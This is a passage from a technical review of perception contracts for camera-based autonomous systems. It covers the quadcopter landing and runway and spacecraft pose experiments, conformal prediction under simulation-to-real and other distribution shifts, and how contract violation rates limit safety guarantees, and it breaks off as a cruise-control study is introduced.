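Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a frozen contract in the real world, and their experiment is one of the few to change a single condition in steps. Their 36 cm wide quadcopter flew in a 6 m × 6 m × 3 m space. Standard software computed the landing pad's position from 320 × 240 pixel camera images of a square black-and-white marker on the pad. The experimenters had measured the pad's position beforehand and tracked the quadcopter's position with a motion-capture system, so they knew the true value for every image.

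The 5,000 fitting samples came from programmed quadcopter flights that covered many positions and speeds. Each test measured how often the true pad position lay outside the inverse contract's ellipsoid, using about 300 new measurements from manual flight.

Most of the perception error in this system occurs because the camera and the motion-capture system are not synchronized, so the software combines an image with a quadcopter position from a slightly different moment. The buffer size setting controls how far the images lag. Sun and colleagues collected the training data with a buffer size of 1, then repeated the test at sizes from 1 to 5 without retraining the contract.

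| Buffer size | Error of the contract | Approximate misses in 300 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.19% | fewer than 1 |
| 2 | 0.93% | 3 |
| 3 | 2.05% | 6 |
| 4 | 4.07% | 12 |
| 5 | 11.05% | 33 |

The error rate below 0.2% on test data therefore holds only for the buffer size used in training. Changing the buffer size by four steps, to 5, raised the error rate nearly 60-fold, although the room, the camera and the marker stayed the same. The rise after the first step is not statistically clear, since three misses in 300 are compatible with any rate from 0.2% to 2.9%. The overall rise is clear, since the 95% interval at buffer size 5 is about 8% to 15%, if successive measurements are independent.

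The change in timing was probably small. The camera takes 60 images per second, so if each extra buffered image adds one frame of delay, the largest buffer adds 0.07 seconds. A quadcopter moving at 1 m/s covers about 7 cm in that time, and the landing task allows an error of 5 cm to either side.

Sun and colleagues interpret the rising error as a sign that the ellipsoids are tight. This is reasonable, because the extra delay would not have raised the error if the ellipsoids were much larger than necessary. Tight ellipsoids also make the contract useful, since the quadcopter lands only when the ellipsoid fits inside a 10 cm × 10 cm × 5 cm box. But they leave little margin for changes that were not in the training data.

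They also tested landings with the pad at ten random locations. The quadcopter landed safely all ten times with the contract, but failed nine times with a baseline that treated every estimate as almost fully reliable. The contract clearly helped, but with only ten landings, the 95% confidence lower bound on its success rate is 74%. They report no landings with larger buffers.

The error rates in the table are also averages over all measurements, while a landing depends on one measurement whose ellipsoid is small enough. If small ellipsoids miss the true position more often than large ones, a bad landing is more likely than the average suggests.

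The designers fitted this contract to real images from the start, so the experiment measures transfer from one camera setting to another, but not from a simulator to a camera.

*Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) used a neural network to estimate a small wheeled robot's position from a real camera. The bound on the position error is a polygon-like set computed from 95% of the recorded errors. The 95% is a design choice, like the target of a quantile regression, not a measured conformance rate. The study shows that engineers can build such bounds from real data. This avoids the transfer from simulation but requires a labeled data set from every place where the robot will work.

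### Runways from renderings and satellite views

In their 2025 paper on Lyapunov perception contracts, Li and colleagues used images from Gazebo, a robot simulator, for the landing system, again varying the ambient light and the angle of the sun. They also used Google Earth images of actual airports, which are closer to real flight than a rendered runway. These showed Heathrow and Chicago O'Hare along the approach, with the brightness changed to between 0.6 and 1 on the paper's scale and snow added at levels from 0 to 0.4.

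A Lyapunov perception contract guarantees stability. A Lyapunov function measures how far the aircraft is from its reference path, and the contract has to ensure that this measure keeps falling until the aircraft is close to the path, which here means an error of less than 3.6 m. The contract covers only the three position coordinates, because gyroscopes and other onboard sensors measure orientation directly.

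Li and colleagues ran their algorithm on each source of images separately and obtained a contract and an environment set for each. This shows that the method works with both kinds of images, but it does not test whether a contract transfers between them. In describing the method and the two environments, they mention no step in which a contract learned from one source is applied to the other.

Both contracts map each position relative to the touchdown point to a set of permitted position estimates, so a tester could easily count how many estimates from Google Earth images lie in the sets fitted on Gazebo images. The different environment parameters would not prevent this, because M(x) depends only on the state. The test would be valid only if the same trained keypoint detector processed both kinds of images.

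Even a good result on Google Earth images would not establish how often the contract holds with a real camera. Google Earth builds its views from satellite and aerial photographs and renders them from a virtual camera, so they include real buildings and markings but not the lens flare, vibration or motion blur of a camera on a landing aircraft.

Other researchers are assembling more varied runway images. The first version of the LARD dataset, from 2023, combined views generated from Google Earth with a smaller set of real landing videos. *LARD 2.0* (2026) adds images from Bing Maps, ArcGIS and flight simulators, and focuses on how well runway detectors generalize across these sources. It notes that public datasets for runway detection are still scarce. Detection scores measure whether software finds the runway in an image, not whether the resulting position estimate lies in M(x), although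 a detector that misses runways in a new image source will cause violations there.

Valentin and colleagues used the LARD dataset to train a network that predicts the positions of the four runway corners and the uncertainty of each prediction. They trained on about 10,000 images and tested on 1,261 others. The predicted uncertainties were close to correct but slightly too small, so the researchers suggest increasing each standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use.

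Because the standard deviations should be 20% larger, an interval meant to contain 95% of the true coordinates contains about 90% if the errors are normal, as Valentin and colleagues' model assumes. An interval meant for 99.9% contains 99.4%, which is six times as many misses as intended. This shortfall occurs on images from the same dataset, with no change of camera or place. Valentin and colleagues say that further studies are needed on real-world images, and they expect correct uncertainties only where the network generalizes well. In unfamiliar conditions, the network may make large errors while reporting low uncertainty.

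*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to runway detectors on aerial images. The method enlarges the detector's box around a runway so that it contains the true runway with a chosen probability. Calibrating on aerial images does not guarantee the same probability on video from a descending aircraft, because the two kinds of images are not exchangeable.

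### From synthetic images to a real camera

Transfer from a simulator to a real camera matters most, because simulators supply most of the data for contracts. Hsieh, Astorga, Li and their colleagues tested their contracts on rendered images or map views, while Sun and colleagues fitted theirs on real images. None measured how often a contract fitted in simulation holds for a real camera.

Spacecraft researchers have made a closely related measurement. A spacecraft approaching a satellite to repair or remove it has to estimate the satellite's position and orientation from camera images. Labeled images from orbit are hard to get, so engineers train and calibrate on synthetic ones. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) tested how this affects conformal prediction in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, and write that, to the best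 of their knowledge, nobody had studied the effect before.

They used SPEED+, a public dataset with about 60,000 synthetic images of a satellite called Tango and 9,531 real photographs of a physical model of it in a laboratory. The Lightbox group has 6,740 of the photographs, taken in soft light that imitates sunlight reflected from the Earth. The Sunlamp group has the other 2,791, taken in direct light, with strong reflections and lens flare.

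The method has the same two stages as the landing pipeline. A network finds keypoints in the image, and a geometric calculation then turns them into a pose.

1. The network, trained only on synthetic images, predicts a location qₖ for each of 11 keypoints on the satellite and a confidence pₖ for each location.
2. For every synthetic calibration image, the score is the largest value of pₖ · ‖yₖ − qₖ‖ over the 11 keypoints, where yₖ is the true location. A high score means that the network was confident and wrong.
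3. Split conformal prediction turns these scores into a threshold τ. Each predicted keypoint gets a disk of radius τ/pₖ, which is larger where the network is less confident.
4. The output is the set of all poses that would place every keypoint inside its disk.

This set contains the true pose exactly when all 11 true keypoints are in their disks, so the result is a kind of inverse contract. Chenni and colleagues kept the network and threshold fixed and counted how often the set contained the true pose on the real photographs.

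| Coverage specified on synthetic images | Coverage on Lightbox | Coverage on Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 10.6% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% |

The left column shows the level the designers specified. Chenni and colleagues do not report coverage on held-out synthetic images, but the conformal guarantee implies it would be close to that level on average.

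At a specified level of 90%, the violation rate was about 20% in soft light and more than 30% in direct light, compared with the intended 10%. These differences are far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. At a specified level of 70%, coverage fell almost to zero, while at 95% it did not fall.

The pattern could not be this steep if all errors grew by the same factor. For normally distributed errors, a fall from 90% to 80.4% means the errors are 1.3 times as large, while a fall from 70% to 10.4% means they are about eight times as large. More likely, the network makes very small errors on most synthetic images and large ones on a few. On real images, it is off by at least a few pixels almost every time. In the examples that Chenni and colleagues show, the 70% disks have a median radius below 4 pixels, so a slightly larger error is enough to miss them. The 95% threshold has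 to allow for the rare large errors on synthetic images, which leaves enough room for the ordinary errors on real ones.

For perception contracts, this means that one transfer result can't be used in place of another. With the same network and photographs, a designer who tested only the 95% sets would conclude that synthetic calibration works on real images, while one who tested only the 80% sets would conclude that it is useless. This is another reason to test the exact sets used in the correctness proof.

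Chenni and colleagues also separated two kinds of failure. Sometimes no pose fits all the disks, so the pose set is empty and the spacecraft can tell that something is wrong. Other times the failure is silent, because the set looks normal but excludes the true pose. At the 90% level, silent failures made up 8.0% of the Lightbox images and 18.1% of the Sunlamp images. At the 80% level, they exceeded 40% in both groups. Both kinds count as violations in a safety proof made in advance, but a spacecraft in operation can respond only to the empty sets.

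A second study of the same photographs, *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026), measured how much larger the sets would have to be to contain the true value 90% of the time. The researchers calibrated several pose estimators at a 90% level on 1,000 held-out synthetic images, using spheres for position and cones for orientation. The sets were about the right size on fresh synthetic images, but on the real photographs they would have had to be 1.2 to 13 times as large.

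This growth factor determines whether a contract can still be used, because correctness limits the radius. Suppose a landing contract permits height errors of 2 m at some point of the approach, and the correctness check succeeds up to 3 m. With a growth factor of 1.2, the contract could be widened to 2.4 m and remain in use, but with a factor of 13 it would have to permit errors of 26 m, and safety could no longer be proved.

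The factor was largest for the estimators with sharper predictions. Some other estimators had low factors, but only because their cones were already too wide on synthetic images to be informative. The quadcopter's tight ellipsoids and the small disks in the SPEED+ tests failed in the same way as the sharper estimators. Sets that closely fit the errors in one setting tend to leave little margin for the errors in another. Comparing contracts by size alone therefore favors those that may transfer worst.

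Chenni and colleagues restored coverage on the real photographs to between 92.4% and 93.6% at the 90% level by altering the synthetic calibration images to look like real ones and calibrating again. Because they recalibrated, this result does not count as transfer. Recalibrating also made the sets much larger. In the published examples, the median disk radius rose from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

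Both spacecraft studies are analogous evidence, not tests of a perception contract. The photographs are separate images rather than frames from a controlled approach, and there is no correctness proof for the sets. The photographs also show only one model in one laboratory under two kinds of light. With 9,531 photographs, the rates for these two settings are precise, but two settings are a small sample of real conditions. Chenni and colleagues trained their network only on synthetic images, and a landing system whose training included images of real runways might lose less.

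On the other hand, a laboratory is in some ways an easy case, because the researchers knew the satellite's exact shape and controlled the light. A runway can have tyre marks, rain and other aircraft, which a simulator may leave out. The loss for a landing contract could be larger or smaller than on SPEED+, and measuring it requires labeled images from real approaches.

Even a small test of this kind could reveal losses this large. If a contract's conformance fell from 90% to 80%, as on Lightbox, 200 independent real images would show a statistically significant drop about 98% of the time. For a fall to 66%, as on Sunlamp, 50 images would be enough. It would be harder to measure the aircraft's true position for each image and to take the images on enough different days that they count as independent.

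## Estimating conformance after a shift

Labeled images from new conditions are expensive, so testers want to calculate the new conformance rate from the samples they already have. Whether this is possible depends on what has changed.

- In a state shift, the vehicle visits other states, for example because a new controller flies a steeper approach.
- In a condition shift, known conditions occur in other proportions, as when an aircraft moves to an airport where the sun is often low.
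- In an image shift, the images themselves change, so the same state and the same nominal conditions give different outputs. A new camera causes an image shift, and so does the step from a simulator to a real camera.

### Reweighting old samples

Let c(x, e) be the probability that the output conforms in state x and environment e. The old conformance rate is the average of c over the old distribution D, written E_D[c]. After a shift, states and environments follow a new distribution D′, and the probability of conforming may be a different function c′. The new rate is p′ = E_D′[c′], and the change from the old rate p has two parts:

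p′ − p = (E_D′[c] − E_D[c]) + E_D′[c′ − c].

State and condition shifts cause the difference in parentheses. Image shifts cause the last term.

A tester can correct for the difference in parentheses by importance weighting. Each old sample gets the weight w(x, e) = D′(x, e)/D(x, e), the ratio of the new probability density to the old one. The old density then cancels in the average, so E_D[w · c] = E_D′[c]. With Zᵢ = 1 for a conforming output and 0 for a violation, the estimate of the new rate is

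Σᵢ wᵢZᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

In an invented example, 10% of the images in a landing sample show a low sun, and the violation rate is 20% in those images and 2% in the others. The overall violation rate is 3.8%. At the new airport, the sun is low in 30% of images. Images with a low sun therefore get a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3 and the others get 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, which raises the estimated violation rate to 7.4%. The tester needs only weather records to make this estimate, not new camera images.

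Suppose the new airport's aircraft also have a different camera, which doubles both violation rates. The true total is then 14.8%, but the weighted estimate is still 7.4%, because the old outputs contain no information about c′, however they are weighted. This usually happens when a contract moves from simulation to a real camera.

Whether a shift counts as a condition shift or an image shift depends on what the tester recorded. If the old sample includes wet runways labeled as wet, more frequent rain is a condition shift, and weights can correct for it. If nobody recorded the rain, the outputs change under the same recorded light, so this is an image shift. Recording more factors therefore lets the tester correct for more shifts. For pipelines with memory, such as the racing drone's, even a new controller can change c.

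Weights could also help test whether the sampling distribution explains why Li and colleagues found a higher conformance rate for their landing contract in flight (98.6%) than on the fitting sample (92.4%). If it does, weighting the fitting samples by how often the flights visited each state should give a rate near 98.6%. A rate near 92.4% would count against this explanation.

### What the weights cost

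Weighting reduces the amount of information in a sample. A common rule of thumb for independent samples puts the effective sample size at

(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

If the landing sample has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them with a low sun, the weights reduce its effective size to about 6,900. If only 10 images show a low sun, each gets a weight of 300, and the effective size drops to about 110. Nearly a third of the estimate then depends on ten images. If no image shows a low sun, the weight is undefined, and the old sample can't support any estimate for the new airport.

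Conformal prediction can use the same weights. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) developed the method for cases where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and response stays the same. State and condition shifts fit this description if the input is the state and environment and the response is the perception output.

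1. Compute the scaled error of each calibration sample, as in ordinary conformal prediction.
2. Give each calibration sample its weight w(xᵢ, eᵢ), and give the new sample its own weight w(x, e).
3. Divide every weight by the sum of all of them, including the new one, so that the shares add up to 1.
4. Starting from the smallest score, add up the shares of the calibration samples until they reach 1 − α. The score at that point is the multiplier.

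If the weights are correct, the new output lies in its prediction set with probability at least 1 − α. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that approximate weights give only approximate coverage.

The shares of the calibration samples may add up to less than 1 − α, in which case the set contains every possible output. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the exact condition, which amounts to the new sample's own share being larger than α. In the example with ten low-sun images among 10,000, a new low-sun image has a share of 300/10,300, or 2.9%. A designer who wants a violation rate of 1% gets no usable set for that image, although 99 calibration samples would be enough without a shift.

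The multiplier depends on the weight of the new sample, and therefore on the light, but the correctness check for a perception contract requires sets M(x) that depend only on the state. A designer can remove the dependence on light by using the largest weight that any new sample could have. A larger weight never makes the sets smaller, so the guarantee still holds, but the sets become larger in ordinary light.

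The same method works for whole runs. Geng and colleagues start each simulated run from a randomly drawn initial state. If only the frequencies of initial states and light conditions change, each run needs one weight. If the controller changes, the runs change too, and the old ones may not resemble any of the new ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a model to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest. They created a shift by resampling the test data so that certain inputs became more common.

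| Method, with a target of 90% | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | not shifted | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true weights | shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, estimated weights | shifted | 91.0% |

The weights restored average coverage, but it varied more from trial to trial than it did without a shift. The smaller effective sample size fully explained the extra variation.

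For the last row, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability r of being new, the input's weight is r/(1 − r). When the classifier was a random forest, r was sometimes exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited r to between 0.01 and 0.99.

This problem would be much worse with camera images. A good classifier can tell almost any rendered runway from a photograph, so the rendered images would get weights near zero and the photographs nearly infinite ones. When a few variables cause the shift, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest computing the weights from those variables alone. For a landing system, they would be the aircraft's state, the light and the sun angle. But this requires that the distribution of images given those variables stay the same, and an image shift violates that assumption.

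### Worst-case bounds

Another group of methods allows any kind of shift but limits its size. The simplest uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. A contract violation is an event in the joint distribution of states, environments and outputs, so the violation rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new joint distributions. This bound also holds for image shifts. If the old rate is 2% and the distance is 5 percentage points, the new rate is at most 7%.

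Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use a broader family of distances called f-divergences. They enlarge conformal prediction sets so that the sets keep almost exactly the chosen coverage for every distribution within a given divergence of the old one. One member of the family is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (w − 1)² over the old distribution, where w is the importance weight. If this divergence is at most ρ and the old violation rate is q, the new rate q′ satisfies

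q′ ≤ q + √(ρ · q(1 − q)).

The low-sun example shows how conservative these bounds are. The old violation rate is 3.8%, and the new rate with the same camera is 7.4%. The share of low-sun images rises from 10% to 30%, so the total variation distance is 20 percentage points and the bound is 23.8%. The chi-squared divergence is 0.44, which gives a bound of 16.5%. Both bounds are correct, but a tester who knows the proportions can get a much closer estimate by using weights.

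The chi-squared formula also assumes that nothing can happen after the shift that was impossible before it, so if q is zero, q′ is zero too, however large ρ is. This is a weakness for cameras, because a new kind of lens flare breaks the assumption. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a distance that allows new events.

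Their model has two parameters. Every score may move by up to ε, and a fraction ρ of the scores may then change to any value at all. If F(q) is the share of old scores that are at most q, a contract with multiplier q has a conformance rate after the shift of at least

F(q − ε) − ρ.

This holds because an old score of at most q − ε stays at or below q unless it belongs to the fraction that may change arbitrarily. With ε = 0, the bound is the total variation bound. With ρ = 0, it is a bound for the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits how far any part of the distribution can move.

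Suppose a landing contract has a multiplier of 1.7, and 90% of the old scores are at most 1.7 and 88% are at most 1.5. For ε = 0.2 and ρ = 2%, the conformance rate after the shift is at least 86%. To keep it at 90%, the designer adds 0.2 to the 92nd percentile of the old scores. If that percentile is 1.8, the multiplier becomes 2.0 and the sets grow by 18%, which may make the correctness check fail.

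The rank also needs a small correction because the calibration sample is finite. With 999 calibration points, it rises from 900 without a shift to 921 in this example. If ρ is as large as the permitted violation rate α, no bounded set has the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration samples. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee that holds with high probability for the particular calibration sample used.

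Chenni and colleagues' spacecraft measurements show why the choice of distance matters. In direct light, their 80% sets contained the true pose only 10.6% of the time. If coverage on new synthetic images was close to 80%, the total variation distance between the two score distributions must be at least 69 points. For the 95% sets, that distance guarantees only 26% coverage, but measured coverage was 96.8%. A total variation bound is therefore too loose to be useful for such a shift. A model of the shift in which most scores move a little could fit much better.

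Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, make a related criticism of total variation, that it can't show how the loss of coverage varies with α. They bound the loss with a Wasserstein distance and separate the effect of a change in the inputs from the effect of a change in how the response depends on them. Their method combines importance weights with a training procedure that keeps this bound small. On six datasets, it reduced the coverage gap to 3.2% and gave prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those from a worst-case method. But it retrains the model, so a tester who used it on a perception system would have to measure the retrained system's errors again.

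### Where the distance comes from

All these bounds require the size of the shift, which can't be estimated from the old data. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that it can't be known without prior knowledge.

Published studies have chosen it in several ways. In two of their experiments, Aolaritei and colleagues created the shift themselves by adding random noise to the images of two standard datasets and giving a known fraction of them wrong labels. They could then set ρ to that fraction. The value of ε depends on how strongly the score reacts to a change in the image. Estimating this sensitivity from data gave a fairly loose bound, so they set ε to 2 by hand, which was enough to reach the target coverage in their tests. For the chi-squared method, they tuned the distance separately for each noise level.

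The third experiment by Aolaritei and colleagues used a real shift, from wildlife cameras at known locations to cameras at new ones. They tried a grid of values for ε and ρ and plotted coverage on the new images. The smallest prediction sets that reached 90% coverage contained about 7 of 182 possible animal classes. This shows that suitable values exist, but finding them required the correct labels of the new images. They leave automatic estimation of the two parameters to future work.

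Cauchois and colleagues estimate the expected size of future shifts from the existing data. According to Aolaritei and colleagues, this involves either assuming a collection of possible shift directions or solving an optimization problem, and they consider the assumptions restrictive. For a new camera, the estimate's usefulness depends on whether the camera's effects resemble any variation in the old images.

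Rahaman and colleagues study a simulated vehicle that has to avoid two moving obstacles, so the errors they measure are in predicted paths rather than camera estimates. A generative model produces artificial errors for the current conditions, and a distance bound accounts for the difference between these and the true errors. They use a few runs in the new conditions to estimate the distance, or calculate a limit for it from the generative model's error on a small validation sample. If they have no data from the new conditions, they pool data from the most similar known conditions.

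The experiments covered ten shifted environments, and the generative model was trained on every second one. Coverage reached the 90% target in all ten with either way of setting the distance. An older method that used fixed calibration data and no correction often led to collisions when the vehicle planned its path only once. The environments left out of training were similar to those included, so the test does not show what happens in unfamiliar conditions. The theorem also requires a true upper limit on the distance, but an estimate from a few runs has sampling error.

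Estimating the distance between a perception contract's old and new scores requires the true state for each new image, because each score measures how far the output is from the center of M(x). A tester who has these true states can count the violations directly, so the worst-case bounds are most useful when the distance comes from another source, such as earlier moves to new sites. Suppose engineers have measured the distance at 19 airports, which requires labeled approaches at each one. If those airports and the next one are exchangeable, the next has a 1 in 20 chance of a larger distance than any of the 19.

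### Recalibrating on a small real sample

Even a small labeled sample from the new conditions avoids these problems. Suppose a tester checks a finished contract on 100 independent frames from a real camera in flight and finds 5 violations. The exact 95% upper limit for the violation rate is about 10%, even if the rate was 0.1% over a million simulated frames. The exact lower limit is about 2%, so the tester could also conclude that the simulated rate doesn't apply to the real camera.

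If the contract fails too often on real frames, the designer can use those frames to recalibrate it. The simulated images still supply the center c(x) and the error scale u(x). Because the real frames set only the multiplier, a hundred of them can be enough. For 95% confidence that the new conformance rate is at least 95%, the multiplier has to be the second-largest of the 100 real scores. The designer then has to check correctness again with the enlarged sets. If they fail, the designer has to improve the perception system or restrict the conditions.

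The real frames have to be independent draws from the conditions in which the system is used, so 100 frames from a single sunny afternoon are not enough. The error scale u(x) also has to fit the real camera's errors. For example, if real errors grow faster near the runway than simulated ones, the sets become too large everywhere else.

### Combining real and simulated frames

A statistical method called prediction-powered inference can combine a few real labels with many cheap, possibly wrong ones. For a perception contract, the tester renders a simulated twin of each real frame, with the same state and the same light, and runs perception on both. Let Rᵢ be 1 if the output for real frame i is a violation, and let Sᵢ be 1 if the output for its twin is a violation. The tester also runs perception on N further simulated frames, with states and conditions in the same proportions as in the real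 sample. The estimated real violation rate is

(1/N) · Σⱼ Sⱼ + (1/n) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Sᵢ).

The first sum is the simulated violation rate over the N further frames. The second corrects that rate using the n pairs. The estimate is correct on average however bad the simulator is, because any error in the simulated rate appears in both sums with opposite signs.

The combined estimate is more precise when the same frames fail in reality and in simulation. Suppose the violation rate is 5% in both, and four fifths of the real violations also occur in the paired simulated frames. With 100 pairs and a very large number of simulated frames, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the real frames alone. If real and simulated violations are unrelated, the standard error rises to 3.1 points, which is worse than not using the simulator. The tester can avoid this by multiplying the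 simulated terms by a factor chosen from the data, which shrinks toward zero when the simulator is uninformative.

With so few real frames, adding simulated data lowers the guaranteed upper limit only slightly. The real violation rate is at most the simulated rate plus the rate of real violations without a violating twin. If one of the five violations in 100 real frames has no violating twin, the exact 95% upper limit for the second rate is 4.7%. With a simulated rate of 5%, the upper limit for the real rate is then 9.7%, compared with 10.2% from the real frames alone.

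Each simulated frame must be paired with a real one, because a conformance rate measured on unrelated simulated frames adds no information about the real camera, however many frames it includes. To render the simulated twin of each real frame, the tester needs that frame's true state and a good description of its lighting.

### Detecting a shift without labels

Unlabeled images are much easier to get than labeled ones, since every flight produces them. To check for a shift, one can train a classifier to tell new images from old ones, then test it on images it has not seen. Without a shift, its answers are no better than guesses, and on 100 test images, half of them new, it would get 59 or more right only 4% of the time. A score that high is therefore evidence of a shift. The same test can compare the perception model's outputs or confidence scores instead of images.

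Passing such a test does not guarantee that the contract still holds. The new sample may have missed rare bad conditions such as glare, or the classifier may be too weak to find a difference that exists. An accuracy of *a* proves that the total variation distance between the two sets of images is at least 2*a* − 1, but it gives no upper limit, because a better classifier might be more accurate. The test therefore can't supply the distance that the worst-case bounds require.

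Some failures don't change the distribution of outputs, so a test on outputs does not detect them. Suppose the stored coordinates of a runway are wrong, so every position estimate is off by 2 m to one side. The controller steers until the estimates follow the planned path, which puts the aircraft 2 m beside it. The estimates are then distributed as before, but if M permits only 1 m of error, every one of them violates it. The images differ slightly because the aircraft is off the path, but images from an ordinary approach in a crosswind can look the same.

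Detecting a shift does not prove that conformance has dropped. A classifier could easily separate the synthetic spacecraft images from the real photographs, yet Chenni and colleagues' 95% sets held on both groups of photographs. When engineers detect a shift, they can collect labeled frames and use them to check whether the violation rate has changed.

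## What a nonzero violation rate leaves of the safety claim

The safety proof for a perception contract no longer applies once a perception output falls outside M(xₜ). The controller may then give a command not covered by the calculation of the next reachable set, Sₜ₊₁, so the next state may lie outside Sₜ₊₁.

After a violation, later outputs that satisfy the contract don't restore the proof. Sₜ₊₂ covers only the states that can follow from Sₜ₊₁, so an aircraft outside Sₜ₊₁ may still be outside Sₜ₊₂, even with a perfect estimate. It may also have reached states where nobody tested the contract.

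The proof applies again if the next state lies in Sₜ₊₁ despite the violation. Suppose M permits height estimates between 54 m and 65 m and the pipeline returns 66 m. The controller reacts almost as it would to 65 m, so the aircraft probably stays inside its reachable set unless it was already near the edge. A run can leave the reachable sets only after a violation, but many violations may do no harm, and the violation rate counts these along with the harmful ones.

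### Adding up the steps

A weaker claim is still possible, about the probability of leaving the reachable sets. Let Vₜ be the event that the first violation of a run happens at step t. A run that leaves the reachable sets within T steps must have had a first violation at one of these steps. No run has two first violations, so the probabilities add up:

P(leaving within T steps) ≤ P(V₀) + P(V₁) + … + P(Vₜ₌T₋₁).

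The right-hand side is the share of runs with at least one violation. Testers often know only how often single outputs violate the contract. Let qₜ be the probability that output t is a violation, whether or not it is the first. Since P(Vₜ) is at most qₜ,

P(leaving within T steps) ≤ q₀ + q₁ + … + q_{T−1} = T · q̄,

where q̄ is the average violation rate over the steps of a run. The product T · q̄ is the expected number of violations per run.

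This second bound is close to the first if violations are rare and scattered. With independent violations at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a run of 1,000 steps has a 9.5% chance of containing one, and the sum is 10%. If violations come in clusters, the sum can be far too high. If one 1,000-step run in 100 consists entirely of violations and the others have none, the sum is 1,000%, although only 1% of runs contain a violation.

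### When a measured rate can be used

The probabilities qₜ refer to the states the closed loop reaches and the conditions it runs in. A rate q measured on a sampling distribution D can replace q̄ if D matches the distribution of states and environments in actual runs. Recorded runs under the same controller provide a sample from that distribution.

A sample from elsewhere can still give a bound if the two distributions are not too different. Suppose the probability density of the loop's states and environments, averaged over the steps of a run, is nowhere more than C times the density of D. Then every kind of violation is at most C times as frequent in runs as in the sample, so q̄ ≤ C · q and

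P(leaving within T steps) ≤ T · C · q.

For example, if a tester samples a block of airspace uniformly and the flights spread evenly over one fiftieth of it, C is 50. A measured rate of one in a million then gives a 5% bound for a 1,000-step run, instead of 0.1%. If the flights reach states that D never produces, C is infinite and the sample gives no bound.

C is hard to find because reachable sets limit where the aircraft can be, but not how much time it spends in each place. A good controller brings most flights close to a single line, where their density may be thousands of times that of a uniform sample. A tester who needs recorded flights to estimate C may as well measure the violation rate on them directly.

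### Thirty safe landings with about 410 violations

The 30 simulated landings that Li and colleagues flew in 2023 meet the sampling condition because they are closed-loop runs. At 98.6% conformance, the roughly 30,000 outputs include 410 violations, or about 14 per landing. The violation probabilities summed over the steps of a landing therefore also come to about 14, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

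Yet all 30 landings met the safety requirement, and only one left the computed reachable set. Li and colleagues attribute that exit to imperfect conformance. If the software computed the reachable set correctly, that landing must have included at least one contract violation.

These outcomes are consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit. Part of the gap may come from violations clustering within runs, since the sum counts every violation but the proof stops applying at the first one.

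The geometry also leaves a margin for error. The reachable set calculation assumes the worst permitted output at every step, which never happens in a real flight, and the safety requirement's boxes are larger than the reachable set. The landing that left the reachable set stayed within those boxes.

A single bad estimate also affects the controller only briefly. At 10 m/s, the published controller changes the yaw rate by 0.1 radians per second for each meter of estimated sideways error. If the 1,000 steps cover the whole 230-second approach, each lasts 0.23 seconds. Suppose one position estimate is 5 m off to the side and the rest are accurate. The published equations then give a displacement that peaks at about 0.7 m and shrinks to less than 2 cm within ten seconds. If the same error lasts for 14 steps in a row, the aircraft ends up about 6 m off its path. Fourteen violations per landing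 can therefore be almost harmless or serious, depending on how they are spaced.

The 30 landings by themselves also give a lower limit on the share of landings that are safe. With no failures in 30 independent runs, the exact 95% limit is 0.05^(1/30), or about 90%. The system stayed inside the reachable set in 29 of the 30 runs, which gives a limit of 85% for staying inside it. The racing drone stayed inside its reachable set in all 20 flights, despite a violation rate of 6.4%, which gives a limit of 86%.

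These limits apply to initial states and light or fog conditions drawn as in the tests, and they don't depend on the contract. Using the contract to support a stronger claim would require a much lower violation rate or a different proof.

### How low the rate would have to be

Suppose the goal is for at most one landing in 1,000 to leave the reachable set. With 1,000 outputs per landing, the violation rates of the outputs add up to at most 0.001 only if their average is at most one in a million. The measured rate of 1.4% is about 14,000 times as high.

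By the 3/n rule, showing a violation rate below one in a million per output takes about 3 million independent outputs without a violation. A test of 3,000 complete landings without a violation directly supports a rate below one in 1,000 per landing. These landings contain the same number of images, but only the landings have to be independent, so a rate per output has no advantage over a rate per run for this purpose.

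For large transport aircraft, US and European certification guidance sets the target for catastrophic failures at about one in a billion per flight hour. If the violation rate is summed over 1,000 outputs, meeting that target on a one-hour flight with one landing would require a rate of one in a trillion per output, which no image-based test can demonstrate.

The comparison only indicates the scale, because leaving the boxes is not a catastrophe. The aircraft has to abandon the approach, which is expensive but normally safe. That safeguard works only if something other than the camera pipeline can detect that the aircraft has left the boxes. If the camera's position estimate is wrong, a check based on the same estimate may show the aircraft on its planned path.

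### Crashes in adaptive cruise control

In the cruise-control study by Miao and colleagues, nonconformance accompanied real safety failures. They posted the study in 2026, but an earlier manuscript of theirs has the same main result. The perception software is also older, with the vehicle detector YOLOv8n dating from 2023 and the lane detector LaneNet from 2018.

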